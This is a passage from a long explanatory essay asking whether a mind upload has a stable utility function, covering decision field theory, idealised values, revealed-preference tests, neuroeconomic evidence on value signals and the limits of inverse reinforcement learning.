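| 1 | Work | +4 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | Rest | +4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | Social | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| 4 | Social | −10 | −12 | −18 |

If the total starts at 0 and the threshold is 8 points in either direction, the upload chooses the paper at the second moment. If the threshold is 12, it keeps thinking and chooses the friend at the fourth moment. If the threshold is 8 but the total starts at −6, perhaps because the last visit went well, it chooses the friend at the third moment. The payoffs and the order of attention are the same in all three cases.

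A defender of utility functions could call this noise. If the upload divides its attention equally between the drives, the total moves towards the friend by an average of two-thirds of a point per moment. With a high enough threshold, the upload would nearly always choose the friend, which is also what it would choose by adding the scores. Sotala accepts that the process may be a by-product of limited computing power, and that a person's utility function could perhaps be defined as the one they would follow without that limit.

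But this defence depends on how the upload divides its attention. The total tends towards the friend only if the social drive gets more than two-sevenths of the upload's attention, or about 29 per cent. If it got 20 per cent, the total would tend towards the paper, and more time to think would make the upload more likely to choose it. Unlimited computing power would remove the noise, but it would not determine how much attention each drive should get.

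According to the theory, people also pay more attention to an action's consequences as they get closer to committing to it, and this increase is steeper for bad consequences than for good ones. An upload that agrees in March to give a talk in June may therefore want to cancel on the morning of the talk, even if the talk's payoffs have not changed.

Sotala had come across the theory only two days earlier and did not vouch for it. One reader objected that the evidence came from artificial laboratory tasks, and that economists predict real behaviour quite well with a simple model of rational choice. Sotala agreed that utility functions can be useful simplifications. He also thought the 1993 version was still too close to classical decision theory, because it assumes that the payoffs themselves never change.

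### Values learned from language

In *Computational anatomy of human values*, Beren Millidge (2023) uses neuroscience and machine learning to try to explain where people's values come from and why they change. He warns that his account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

The account begins with learning from reward and borrows from a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit, making her more likely to have them in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on her decisions a shard. Different rewards produce different shards, so a person's shards need not be consistent with one another.

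According to Millidge, rewards guide people well while they are hungry or in danger. Once people have food and safety, strong rewards are rare, and they instead ask what they should do. They answer with concepts learned from their culture, mostly through language. For instance, a person can plan by asking what a good friend would do, without having been rewarded for that particular action. The brain can also attach reward to such concepts, so that people come to care about them for their own sake.

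On this account, values depend on habits of thought, a network of concepts, and learned associations between those concepts and reward. All of these keep changing, but not always together. For example, people who give up an ideology often keep judging actions the way it taught them to. Approval can also spread between concepts. A person who favours one political cause may start to favour another because everyone around her mentions them together, even if the two have no logical connection.

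Millidge concludes that the structure of the brain, and not just errors in reasoning, prevents people from being utility maximisers. The brain has no protected region of memory for an unchanging utility function. He thinks this explains why people often don't know what they want from life, why they act against their stated values, and why a conversation or a book can change those values. His claim that people rarely optimise strongly for anything beyond basic needs is less convincing, since professional athletes and company founders often pursue one goal for years, though they may have learned that goal in the way he describes.

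Unlike a brain, an upload could store the associations between its concepts and reward in protected memory, fixing them permanently. But it would still learn, and learning would change the concepts. An upload that always attached the same value to loyalty might see keeping a friend's secret as loyal at twenty-five, and telling the friend a hard truth as loyal at fifty. To keep its values from changing at all, it would also have to stop learning about the things it valued.

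A mind without fixed values might still want to have them. Millidge notes that many people would like to rely less on instinct and habit and more on explicit planning. He takes this as circumstantial evidence that the way humans combine the three may not be stable under reflection.

### Asking a fully informed self

An upload that wants settled values could try asking what it would want if it knew everything relevant. In philosophy, this idea starts from the observation that people can be wrong about what would benefit them. In an example from *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. To account for such mistakes, the philosopher Peter Railton looks to a better-informed version of the person. On his view, as described in *Full Information, Well-Being,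 and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer gwern, describes one of its main difficulties. A judge may not know what a life is like without having lived it, but both of the obvious ways to live several lives have problems.

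An upload could try each of these lives. It could live them one after another, perhaps as a scholar and then as a full-time parent. But it would remember being a scholar throughout its time as a parent, so it would not learn what parenthood is like for someone who has never been anything else. Or it could return to the same saved state before each life. It would then come to each one fresh, but the scholar and the parent might each judge their own life best, and neither would have known both. Rosati (1995) asks whether anyone can evaluate such lives except from within them.

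Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), further objects that the limitations full information would remove help shape how people value things. For a person with one free evening, part of caring about a friend is being willing to give up that evening. An upload that could run a hundred copies of itself would not have to give up anything, so its verdict might not be a better-informed version of the person's.

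gwern replies that Sobel demands a judge who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory could provide. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern discusses, proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to settle ties and cycles. He accepts that the results would be rough, much like comparisons between flavours of ice cream. A reader of gwern's summary suggested that when some informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable. These replies show that people could still learn from informed versions of themselves, but the resulting rankings might be too rough or incomplete to give a utility function. If each win counted for one point, for example, the voting upload's three evenings would tie, because each wins one comparison and loses one.

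### Reflection without a privileged path

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot for its utility function. If we made Clippy more intelligent, we could check the slot to see whether its goal had changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits are tangled together. Reflection is meant to turn this tangle into coherent values. We can't judge a method of reflection by whether it preserves those values, because they don't exist until reflection is finished.

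One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She now regards the change as brainwashing, though she would regard it as a revelation if she read the novel. Knowing more about the novel won't help her decide whether careful reflection should include reading it, because she already knows what it would do to her.

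Carlsmith argues that facts alone can't settle which method of reflection a person should use, because they don't determine how to weigh one value against another. Her current preferences may not settle it either, since she may have conflicting preferences about methods. Choosing the method she would approve of after reflecting is circular, and Carlsmith objects that this kind of approval is too easy to get, since even a person brainwashed into maximising paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

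Even simple circular preferences can be made consistent in several ways. Carlsmith describes a woman named Francene who has circular preferences among three cities, and supposes that she would settle on one ranking if she thought about how much money she could lose. But she could become consistent by giving up any one of her three preferences, and each choice would leave her with a different ranking.

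For the voting upload, the result could depend on the order in which it considers its options. Suppose it compares two evenings, discards the loser and then compares the winner with the third:

- If it starts with the paper and the friend, the paper wins but then loses to sleep.
- If it starts with the friend and sleep, the friend wins but then loses to the paper.
- If it starts with sleep and the paper, sleep wins but then loses to the friend.

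The upload could then make its conclusion permanent by replacing the vote with a sum in which the favoured drive counts double. The table shows the totals for each possible edit.

| Drive that counts double | A: finish the paper | B: see a friend | C: sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Social | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| Rest | 18 | 16 | 24 |

Each edit leads the upload to spend its evening differently, and an upload that had made one edit would have no reason to switch to another. If its work drive counted double, for instance, it would lose 2 points by its current standard by switching to a doubled social drive, and 10 by switching to a doubled rest drive. An upload that gave all three drives equal weight would also want to stay as it was. The upload could therefore be reflectively stable at any of these endpoints, so its stability does not show that it has reached the right one.

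*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* adds that errors are likely to end reflection too soon. Someone trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom could make the task much easier by abandoning one of them, and an abandoned value is unlikely to return. Suppose an upload that weights its drives equally deletes its social drive. It will now choose the paper, which by its old standard is only 2 points worse than the friend. But by its new standard the paper scores 14 and the friend 6, so it would lose 8 points by restoring the social drive and choosing the friend. A small mistake could therefore be enough to remove the drive, but restoring it would be much harder.

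### Could there still be a right answer?

One reply is that there may be facts about how a confused set of motives should become a consistent set of preferences. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and ethics, includes this among six possibilities that he takes seriously. In two of the others, there are facts about what everyone should value. In the last, there are no facts even about what is rational. The remaining three matter most for an upload:

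- There are facts about how to turn drives, emotions and circular preferences into consistent preferences, though different people may end up with different ones.
- There are no such facts, but each person's reflection leads to a single result, which the person can reasonably call their real values.
- There are no such facts, and reflection can lead the same person to different results, depending on the order in which they meet the arguments or even on whether they had coffee first.

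Dai argues that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. If the first possibility is correct, an upload's reflection could reach a single stable endpoint and still be wrong. In a 2025 discussion of uploading, Dai pointed out that an upload might be unable to do the philosophy needed to discover these facts, or might not want to.

It may not be so strange if no such facts exist, though, because Francene could become consistent in several ways. To help the voting upload, the facts would have to determine how much weight to give work, company and sleep, and nobody has yet shown what those facts are.

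Another reply is that different paths of reflection may lead to much the same values, which Carlsmith considers possible. He adds that even if his possible idealised selves disagreed about a lot, almost none of them would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. The three edits in the table would likewise agree on some choices. If the upload could spend the evening staring at a wall, which scores 1 under each drive, that option would total 4 under each edit, far below any other. All three edits would also make the upload prefer seeing a friend who cooks to seeing one who doesn't.

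But for each pair of the original three evenings, the edits produce conflicting rankings. If the upload accepted only the conclusions common to all three edits, it would reject the wall but have no preference between the paper, the friend and sleep. Accepting only what the endpoints have in common could therefore rule out many bad choices but leave the upload's preferences incomplete.

A third reply is that values change, but the way they change could be stable. In a comment on the article about friendly AI problems, Sotala observes that no society has ever reached a final set of values, and suggests that we should perhaps ask what we want the process of change to be like. An upload might be happy for experience, argument and friendship to change its values, but not for a stranger to edit them. This higher-order preference could be reflectively stable even if the upload's other preferences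 kept changing. The upload would refuse an edit that froze its values because the result would conflict with what it wants now, just as Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill.

It is hard to say exactly which changes such an upload should allow. Carlsmith discusses a suggestion, which he credits to Carl Shulman, to distrust any method of persuasion that would work equally well for any message. But many ordinary attachments form in a similar way, since most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there.

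One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested proceeding in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next, but admitted that even early steps could change the balance between conflicting desires. Suppose the upload starts with equal weights and slowly increases the weight of its work drive. It prefers the friend until the weight reaches 1.5, when the paper and the friend both score 19. Going from 1.49 to 1.51 switches its choice to the paper, which scores only 0.04 points lower than the friend at the 1.49 weight. At the original weight, the paper scores 2 points lower. The upload could keep a copy of its original self and ask it to approve the total change. But if that copy could veto any change it disliked, the copy's values would become the fixed standard that the upload was trying to avoid.

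## Do human choices and brains show a single scale of value?

If people make up many of their preferences as they go, their choices should sometimes contradict one another. Economists can test for these contradictions using only a record of what somebody bought and at what prices. Neuroscientists have also looked for a scale the brain might use to compare different kinds of goods.

### What purchases reveal

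In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the other basket was cheaper, she must strictly prefer the one she bought, assuming she always wants more. If she liked them equally, she would have been better off buying the cheaper basket and spending the change on something extra.

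Suppose a person has $10 to spend on two goods, and let (2,4) mean two units of the first and four of the second. When the prices are $1 and $2, she buys (2,4) for $10, although (4,2) costs only $8. When the prices are $2 and $1, she buys (4,2) for $10, although (2,4) now costs $8. Her first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2,4) over (4,2), and her second reveals the opposite.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out conflicts like this one, including those that involve several purchases. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket x to basket y, then x must have cost at least as much as y when the person bought y.

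Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of prices and purchases is consistent with maximising a utility function if and only if it satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), as Fostel, Scarf and Todd put it in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (2003). The function can also be continuous and increasing, which is how *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) defines "well-behaved". If the function didn't have to be increasing, the theorem would be trivial, because a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

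A consistent shopper shows how to find such a function. Suppose she buys (6,2) at prices 1 and 2, and (2,6) at prices 2 and 1. Each basket would have cost 14 on the day she bought the other, so there is no conflict. Now give every basket (x,y) the lower of its costs on the two days:

u(x,y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y).

Both purchases score 10. Anything else she could afford on either day cost at most 10 at that day's prices, so it scores no more than 10. Afriat's general method also uses one straight-line function per purchase and takes the lowest value, but it adjusts each line's height and steepness to fit the data.

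GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so researchers often report Afriat's efficiency index as well. The index is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied so that no conflict remains. The inconsistent shopper spent 10 each time and passed over the other basket, which cost 8. With budgets of 8, she could just have afforded the other basket, so neither purchase would reveal a strict preference and the conflict would disappear. Her index is therefore 0.8. A trader could also profit from her by buying each basket on the day it costs 8 and selling it to her on the day she pays 10, for a total gain of 4.

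### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that varied between rounds. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The researchers paid each participant for one round, at 25 cents a point.

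The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's conflicts. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659. Nearly 23 per cent of the real participants had no violations, and more than half scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 rounds and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

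Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those where the person handling the finances scored one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth on average. The main estimate comes from only 517 households and is fairly imprecise, but it barely changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for income in earlier years. They interpret the score as a sign of decision-making ability that matters in many areas of life. Wealthier people may instead score higher because they have had more practice with financial trade-offs.

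A high score does not show that someone's choices make sense. A participant who put every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, would score a perfect 1, even though each account was equally likely to pay and she would often be choosing the one that gave her fewer points. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's choices with a mirror image of them, in which the two accounts were swapped. Someone interested only in the money should be as happy with the mirrored choices as with her own. The average score for the combined choices was 0.733. The researchers also point out that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule to cope with a hard problem, in which case their choices may not reveal their real preferences.

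The task was also too narrow to show much about conflict between motives, because participants exchanged money for money in a single online experiment. With only two goods, any violation of GARP includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, like the two baskets. The voting upload never contradicts itself about any pair of evenings, and its choices form a cycle only when all three are compared. Testing for such a cycle would require at least three goods, such as work, company and sleep.

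Running the test on a whole life would be harder still. Many choices use up time, effort or other people's goodwill, and nobody records how much. People also change. Someone who ignores cots at twenty and buys one at thirty hasn't contradicted herself, though her purchases don't follow one unchanging ranking. A participant could score 1 in the Dutch experiment and still agree in March to give a talk that she wants to cancel in June.

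### Testing the axioms directly

GARP also does not test the independence axiom, so someone could satisfy GARP and still lack a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. In the Allais problem, many people take a certain $500,000 over a gamble that might pay $2,500,000 but might pay nothing, yet prefer a 10 per cent chance of the larger prize to an 11 per cent chance of the smaller one. These choices violate independence without forming a cycle.

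In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) point out that a rule called the priority heuristic can produce these choices without calculating the value of any gamble. The rule compares gambles on one feature at a time and stops at the first clear difference. It starts with the worst prize, where a difference is clear if it is at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer. In the first Allais problem the worst prizes are $500,000 and nothing, so the rule picks the certain $500,000. In the second problem the worst prize is nothing for both gambles, so the rule compares the chances of getting nothing. These are 90 and 89 per cent, and a difference of less than 10 percentage points does not count as clear, so the rule moves on to the largest prize and picks the gamble on $2,500,000.

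People who choose this way don't calculate expected utility, so it would be difficult to recover a utility function from their choices by correcting errors, as the economists who purify preferences hope to do.

Comparing one feature at a time could also lead to intransitive choices. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested this with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and many people chose the larger prize. The first and last gambles had visibly different chances, and some people chose the last because it was more likely to win. Someone who does both prefers each gamble to the next but prefers the last to the first. Tversky selected eight students whose early answers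 suggested this pattern and offered them every pair twenty times. Most of them showed the cycle in the majority of their answers.

The difficulty is how to interpret those majorities. As Tversky himself observed, in a passage that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote, people who face the same choice repeatedly often don't give the same answer each time. Imagine an upload whose ranking of its three evenings depends on its mood:

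- on a third of evenings it ranks the paper first, then the friend, then sleep
- on a third it ranks the friend first, then sleep, then the paper
- on a third it ranks sleep first, then the paper, then the friend.

Over many evenings, this upload would choose the paper over the friend, the friend over sleep, and sleep over the paper, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, even though the upload had a transitive ranking every time it chose.

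There is a stricter test that allows for moods. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. So if somebody always acts on some transitive ranking, however often it changes, their choice frequencies satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The moody upload barely passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. An upload that followed the cycle 80 per cent of the time on each pair would fail, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. No mixture of transitive rankings could explain its choices.

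Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and the data from more than twenty other studies of people and animals in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications of the lottery experiment supported Tversky, but more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence.

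So a lasting cycle like the voting upload's may be uncommon, at least in choices between simple gambles. But the mood explanation does not give people a single fixed utility function, because the moody upload needs a different one for each mood. Three copies of an upload could be started from the same saved state, with the same random noise, and each asked a different question. If their answers formed a cycle, a change of mood could not be the reason.

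### Neurons that track value

Even perfectly consistent choices would not show that a brain calculates values. The economist Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he may not know any. Neuroscientists therefore have to study the brain itself to find out whether it uses a scale of value.

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between juices. Harvard's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains how the researchers worked out what each juice was worth to a monkey. The monkeys generally preferred grape juice to apple juice, but if a monkey chose one unit of grape over three units of apple only half the time, then one unit of grape was worth three of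 apple to that monkey. Some neurons tracked the value, on this scale, of whichever juice the monkey chose. Such a neuron should respond about equally when the monkey chooses one unit of grape and when it chooses three of apple.

Other neurons in the region tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, and a third group tracked which juice the monkey chose. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* suggests the three groups could be the building blocks of a decision circuit, because they represent both the inputs and the outputs of a comparison.

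Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then asked whether the value signals depended on what else was available, and found that they did not (*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*). This matters because a brain that gives each juice one number, whatever the alternative, and always picks the higher number cannot have circular preferences among the juices.

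In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain imaging. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined earlier studies and concluded that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is the main area that represents different rewards on a common scale. Activity there and in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex increases with the value of money, food, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, one study found that part of this region tracks the exchange rate between money and the sight of attractive faces. An upload would need such exchange rates to add up the scores of its drives.

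It is less certain whether these signals cause choices. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt a monkey's decisions, which suggests that they do. But switching off the medial part of the region in rats did not change their choices (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*). Both results can be right, because the studies used different species and may have targeted different parts of the region.

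Another argument for a common scale is theoretical, and the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada calls it the "How else?" argument. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues that storing a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods would soon become too complicated. Fifty kinds of goods would need 1,225 exchange rates, but only 50 values on a common scale. With a common scale, the brain could also respond to a change in one good by updating only that good's value.

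### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value, but they doubt that the neurons represent value. One reason is that most studies find signals that depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If a signal reflects how an option compares with its alternative, the brain must already have compared them, so the signal cannot be an input to that comparison.

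The neurons' activity might also reflect which option is offered rather than its value. With only three juices, a neuron that responds differently to each will quite often respond most to the best and least to the worst by chance. Other neurons will show the reverse order, and many will show neither. Researchers find roughly this mix. Hayden and Niv propose a test that could rule this explanation out. If neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same pattern of activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it.

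Even with perfect recordings, we could not tell whether a neuron tracks an item's value or the person's preference for it. The two can differ, because researchers can make people prefer an item just by drawing their attention to it, without changing what it is worth to them. To tell value from preference, we would need to measure the item's value independently of the person's preferences, and we have no way to do that.

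Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain often learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions earn an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning algorithms strengthen actions that turn out better than expected, and may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then gets as much juice as it can, but these strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

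An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn which option to choose without learning a value for each. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. They later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to pick the option that sometimes punished them, although the other sometimes rewarded them. This is hard to explain if they had stored a value for each option, but it makes sense if they had learned to favor the better option in each pair and avoid the worse.

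Sripada replies that such learning still depends on a common currency. To strengthen the right actions, an algorithm has to combine the rewards that followed them, including food, safety and any others, into a single total. So the brain may use a common scale while it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it acts.

He also suggests how the brain might choose between the systems that value options. Suppose the planning system values one option at 12 and another at 4, while a habit simply favours the second. There is no obvious way to weigh 12 against a habit. But the brain could estimate how well each system has done in the past and how much time and effort it takes, then follow the one that looks more worthwhile. Experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman support this idea. People relied more on planning when more was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved their results.

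This would partly explain how the planner, the habits and the Pavlovian responses combine to produce a choice, a question Muehlhauser left open. It would not give an upload a single scale for outcomes, though. An upload might plan carefully on a quiet morning and follow a habit on a busy one, and if the two systems favoured different options, its choices could conflict.

Sripada grants that someone who uses a shortcut like the priority heuristic does not compare the options themselves on a single scale, although value may have guided her choice of shortcut. He also acknowledges that much of the evidence for a common currency remains contested.

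### A common scale without a utility function

Even if Sripada is right that the brain usually compares options in a common currency, a fixed utility function also requires the values of those options to stay the same from one choice to the next.

The value of an option changes with hunger and thirst. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to the smell of a juice but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A single scale can accommodate this by treating juice when thirsty and juice when full as separate outcomes. But Hayden and Niv warn that if an apple's value may depend on whether someone has just looked at an orange, values can explain any choice and add nothing to a record of what happened.

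A more serious problem arises when the value of an option depends on the other options. Sripada gives the example of two job candidates who appeal to people about equally. The first has a good personality and a poor work ethic, and the second has the reverse. A third candidate, who closely resembles the first, is then added. If each candidate had a fixed value, and people chose candidates in proportion to their values, each would get about a third of the choices. In experiments, however, the second candidate keeps about half, and the two similar ones share the rest.

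Sripada explains this with a later version of decision field theory, in which the hard worker gains when people attend to work ethic and the other two split the advantage when people attend to personality. He concedes that such effects are a decisive problem for standard expected utility theory. But he argues that a brain can use a common currency without satisfying that theory's axioms, because attention and noise affect how it calculates each value.

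The upload with three drives shows how much the two ideas can differ. Suppose each drive scores the available evenings from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with the others in proportion, and the upload picks the evening with the highest total. The table uses the same scores as before.

| Evenings on offer | Total for the paper | Total for the friend | Total for sleep | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, friend | 2 | 1 | – | Paper |
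| Friend, sleep | – | 2 | 1 | Friend |
| Sleep, paper | 1 | – | 2 | Sleep |
| All three | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Friend |

A researcher who recorded these totals would find a signal that covers work, company and rest, and is always highest for the evening the upload chooses. Yet the upload's preferences between pairs are circular. When there are only two evenings to choose from, each drive rates one of them 1 and the other 0, so the upload chooses the evening that more drives favor. The upload also turns down the friend when the only alternative is the paper, but chooses the friend when sleep is also an option.

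The cycle appears because each drive rescales its scores separately before the upload adds them. If the upload instead added the original scores and then rescaled the totals to fit the range of its neurons, the order of the totals would not change, and neither would its choices. A signal can therefore depend on the alternatives without causing a cycle. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to change the alternatives and record the ratings within each drive as well as the totals.

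## Can a utility function be read from behaviour or from a complete brain scan?

Economists can test whether a person's purchases fit some utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer the function from an agent's behaviour. The result depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent makes decisions. With an upload, the observer could also examine the brain's workings directly, which would make some of these assumptions unnecessary.

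### From actions to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The agent then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

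To get from actions to rewards, the observer has to assume a decision rule. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, with some randomness. For an upload choosing between sleep and its paper, the rule is

P(sleep) / P(paper) = exp( [U(sleep) − U(paper)] / σ ),

where σ measures how random the choices are. Suppose the upload chooses sleep on 88 per cent of late nights. The ratio is then about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is about 2. If σ is 1, sleep is worth 2 points more than the paper, and if σ is 2, it is worth 4 points more. A wrong guess about σ therefore only rescales the rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. But if the upload had a tendency to choose the worse option, the same 88 per cent would mean that the paper was worth more than sleep.

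### Sleeping for the sake of the paper

Even an observer who knew the decision rule could not always work out the rewards. Suppose a tired upload can keep working tonight, which is worth 4 points to it, or go to bed. Sleep itself is worth nothing to it, but if it wakes up rested, it can finish the paper tomorrow for 10 points. It multiplies tomorrow's points by 0.9, so going to bed is worth 9 points and it chooses bed.

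Now imagine an upload that gets 9 points for going to bed. If it wakes up rested the next day, it gets nothing for finishing the paper and loses 10 points if it doesn't finish. Each plan has the same total as before:

| Plan | Upload that sleeps for the sake of the paper | Upload that likes going to bed |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, then finish the paper | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Sleep, then do nothing | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
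| Keep working tonight | 4 | 4 |

The two uploads will behave identically, although one values the paper and the other values going to bed. In general, an observer can replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and h is any function of the state. In the example, h is 10 for waking up rested and 0 otherwise. The added terms cancel over time, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that behaviour alone determines rewards only up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones.

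The two uploads would behave differently if their surroundings changed. Suppose building work next door means that neither ever wakes up rested. The upload that cares about the paper would keep working, since going to bed would gain it nothing. The other would still go to bed for its 9 points, and would lose nothing the next day, because the 10-point loss applies only when it wakes up rested. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. A programmer could easily arrange this for an upload by changing its simulated bedroom.

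### Values and decision rules

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help if their decision rule is unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the decision rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness, and the person's behaviour is p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

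Suppose an upload always goes to bed when it could be working on its paper late at night, and always works on the paper in the morning. At least three pairs of values and decision rules produce this behaviour:

| What the upload values | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| Sleep at night, the paper in the morning | Choose the best option |
| The paper at night, sleep in the morning | Choose the worst option |
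| Nothing | Follow a fixed timetable |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function. An upload that goes to bed every night could therefore value only building sandcastles and be very bad at pursuing that goal.

This uncertainty could lead an AI that is trying to help the upload to serve it badly. Suppose each evening is worth +1 if the upload does what it values and −1 otherwise, and the AI arranges for the upload to work on 30 evenings out of 100 and sleep on the other 70. If the upload values the paper, the total is −40, which is 140 short of the best possible 100. If it values sleep, the total is 40, which is 60 short. These two shortfalls add up to 200 for any plan, so every plan risks a shortfall of at least 100, half of the worst possible. Armstrong and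 Mindermann take the general version of this result from a 2017 paper by Everitt, Krakovna and others.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function, taken as a pair, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the upload's behaviour is a million bits long. The pair in which the upload values nothing needs this program, plus a few bits for a reward function that is always zero and a planner that ignores it. No other pair can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function would also reproduce the behaviour. So the claim that the upload values nothing is about as simple as any explanation could be.

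We also can't use simplicity to tell the upload's true values from their exact opposites. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few characters.

An explanation that most people would find reasonable is probably longer than these. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values would have to separate this effect from what chocolate and wine are really worth to her. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that her behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to do so. Their evidence includes differences between cultures in how people explain behaviour, and studies in which people changed their minds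 about which choices were rational.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs still allows a description in which the upload values nothing, since that description takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. If we required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, an observer could comply by using a timetable for half of the situations and, for the other half, a reward for doing whatever the upload does.

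### Assumptions that settle the question

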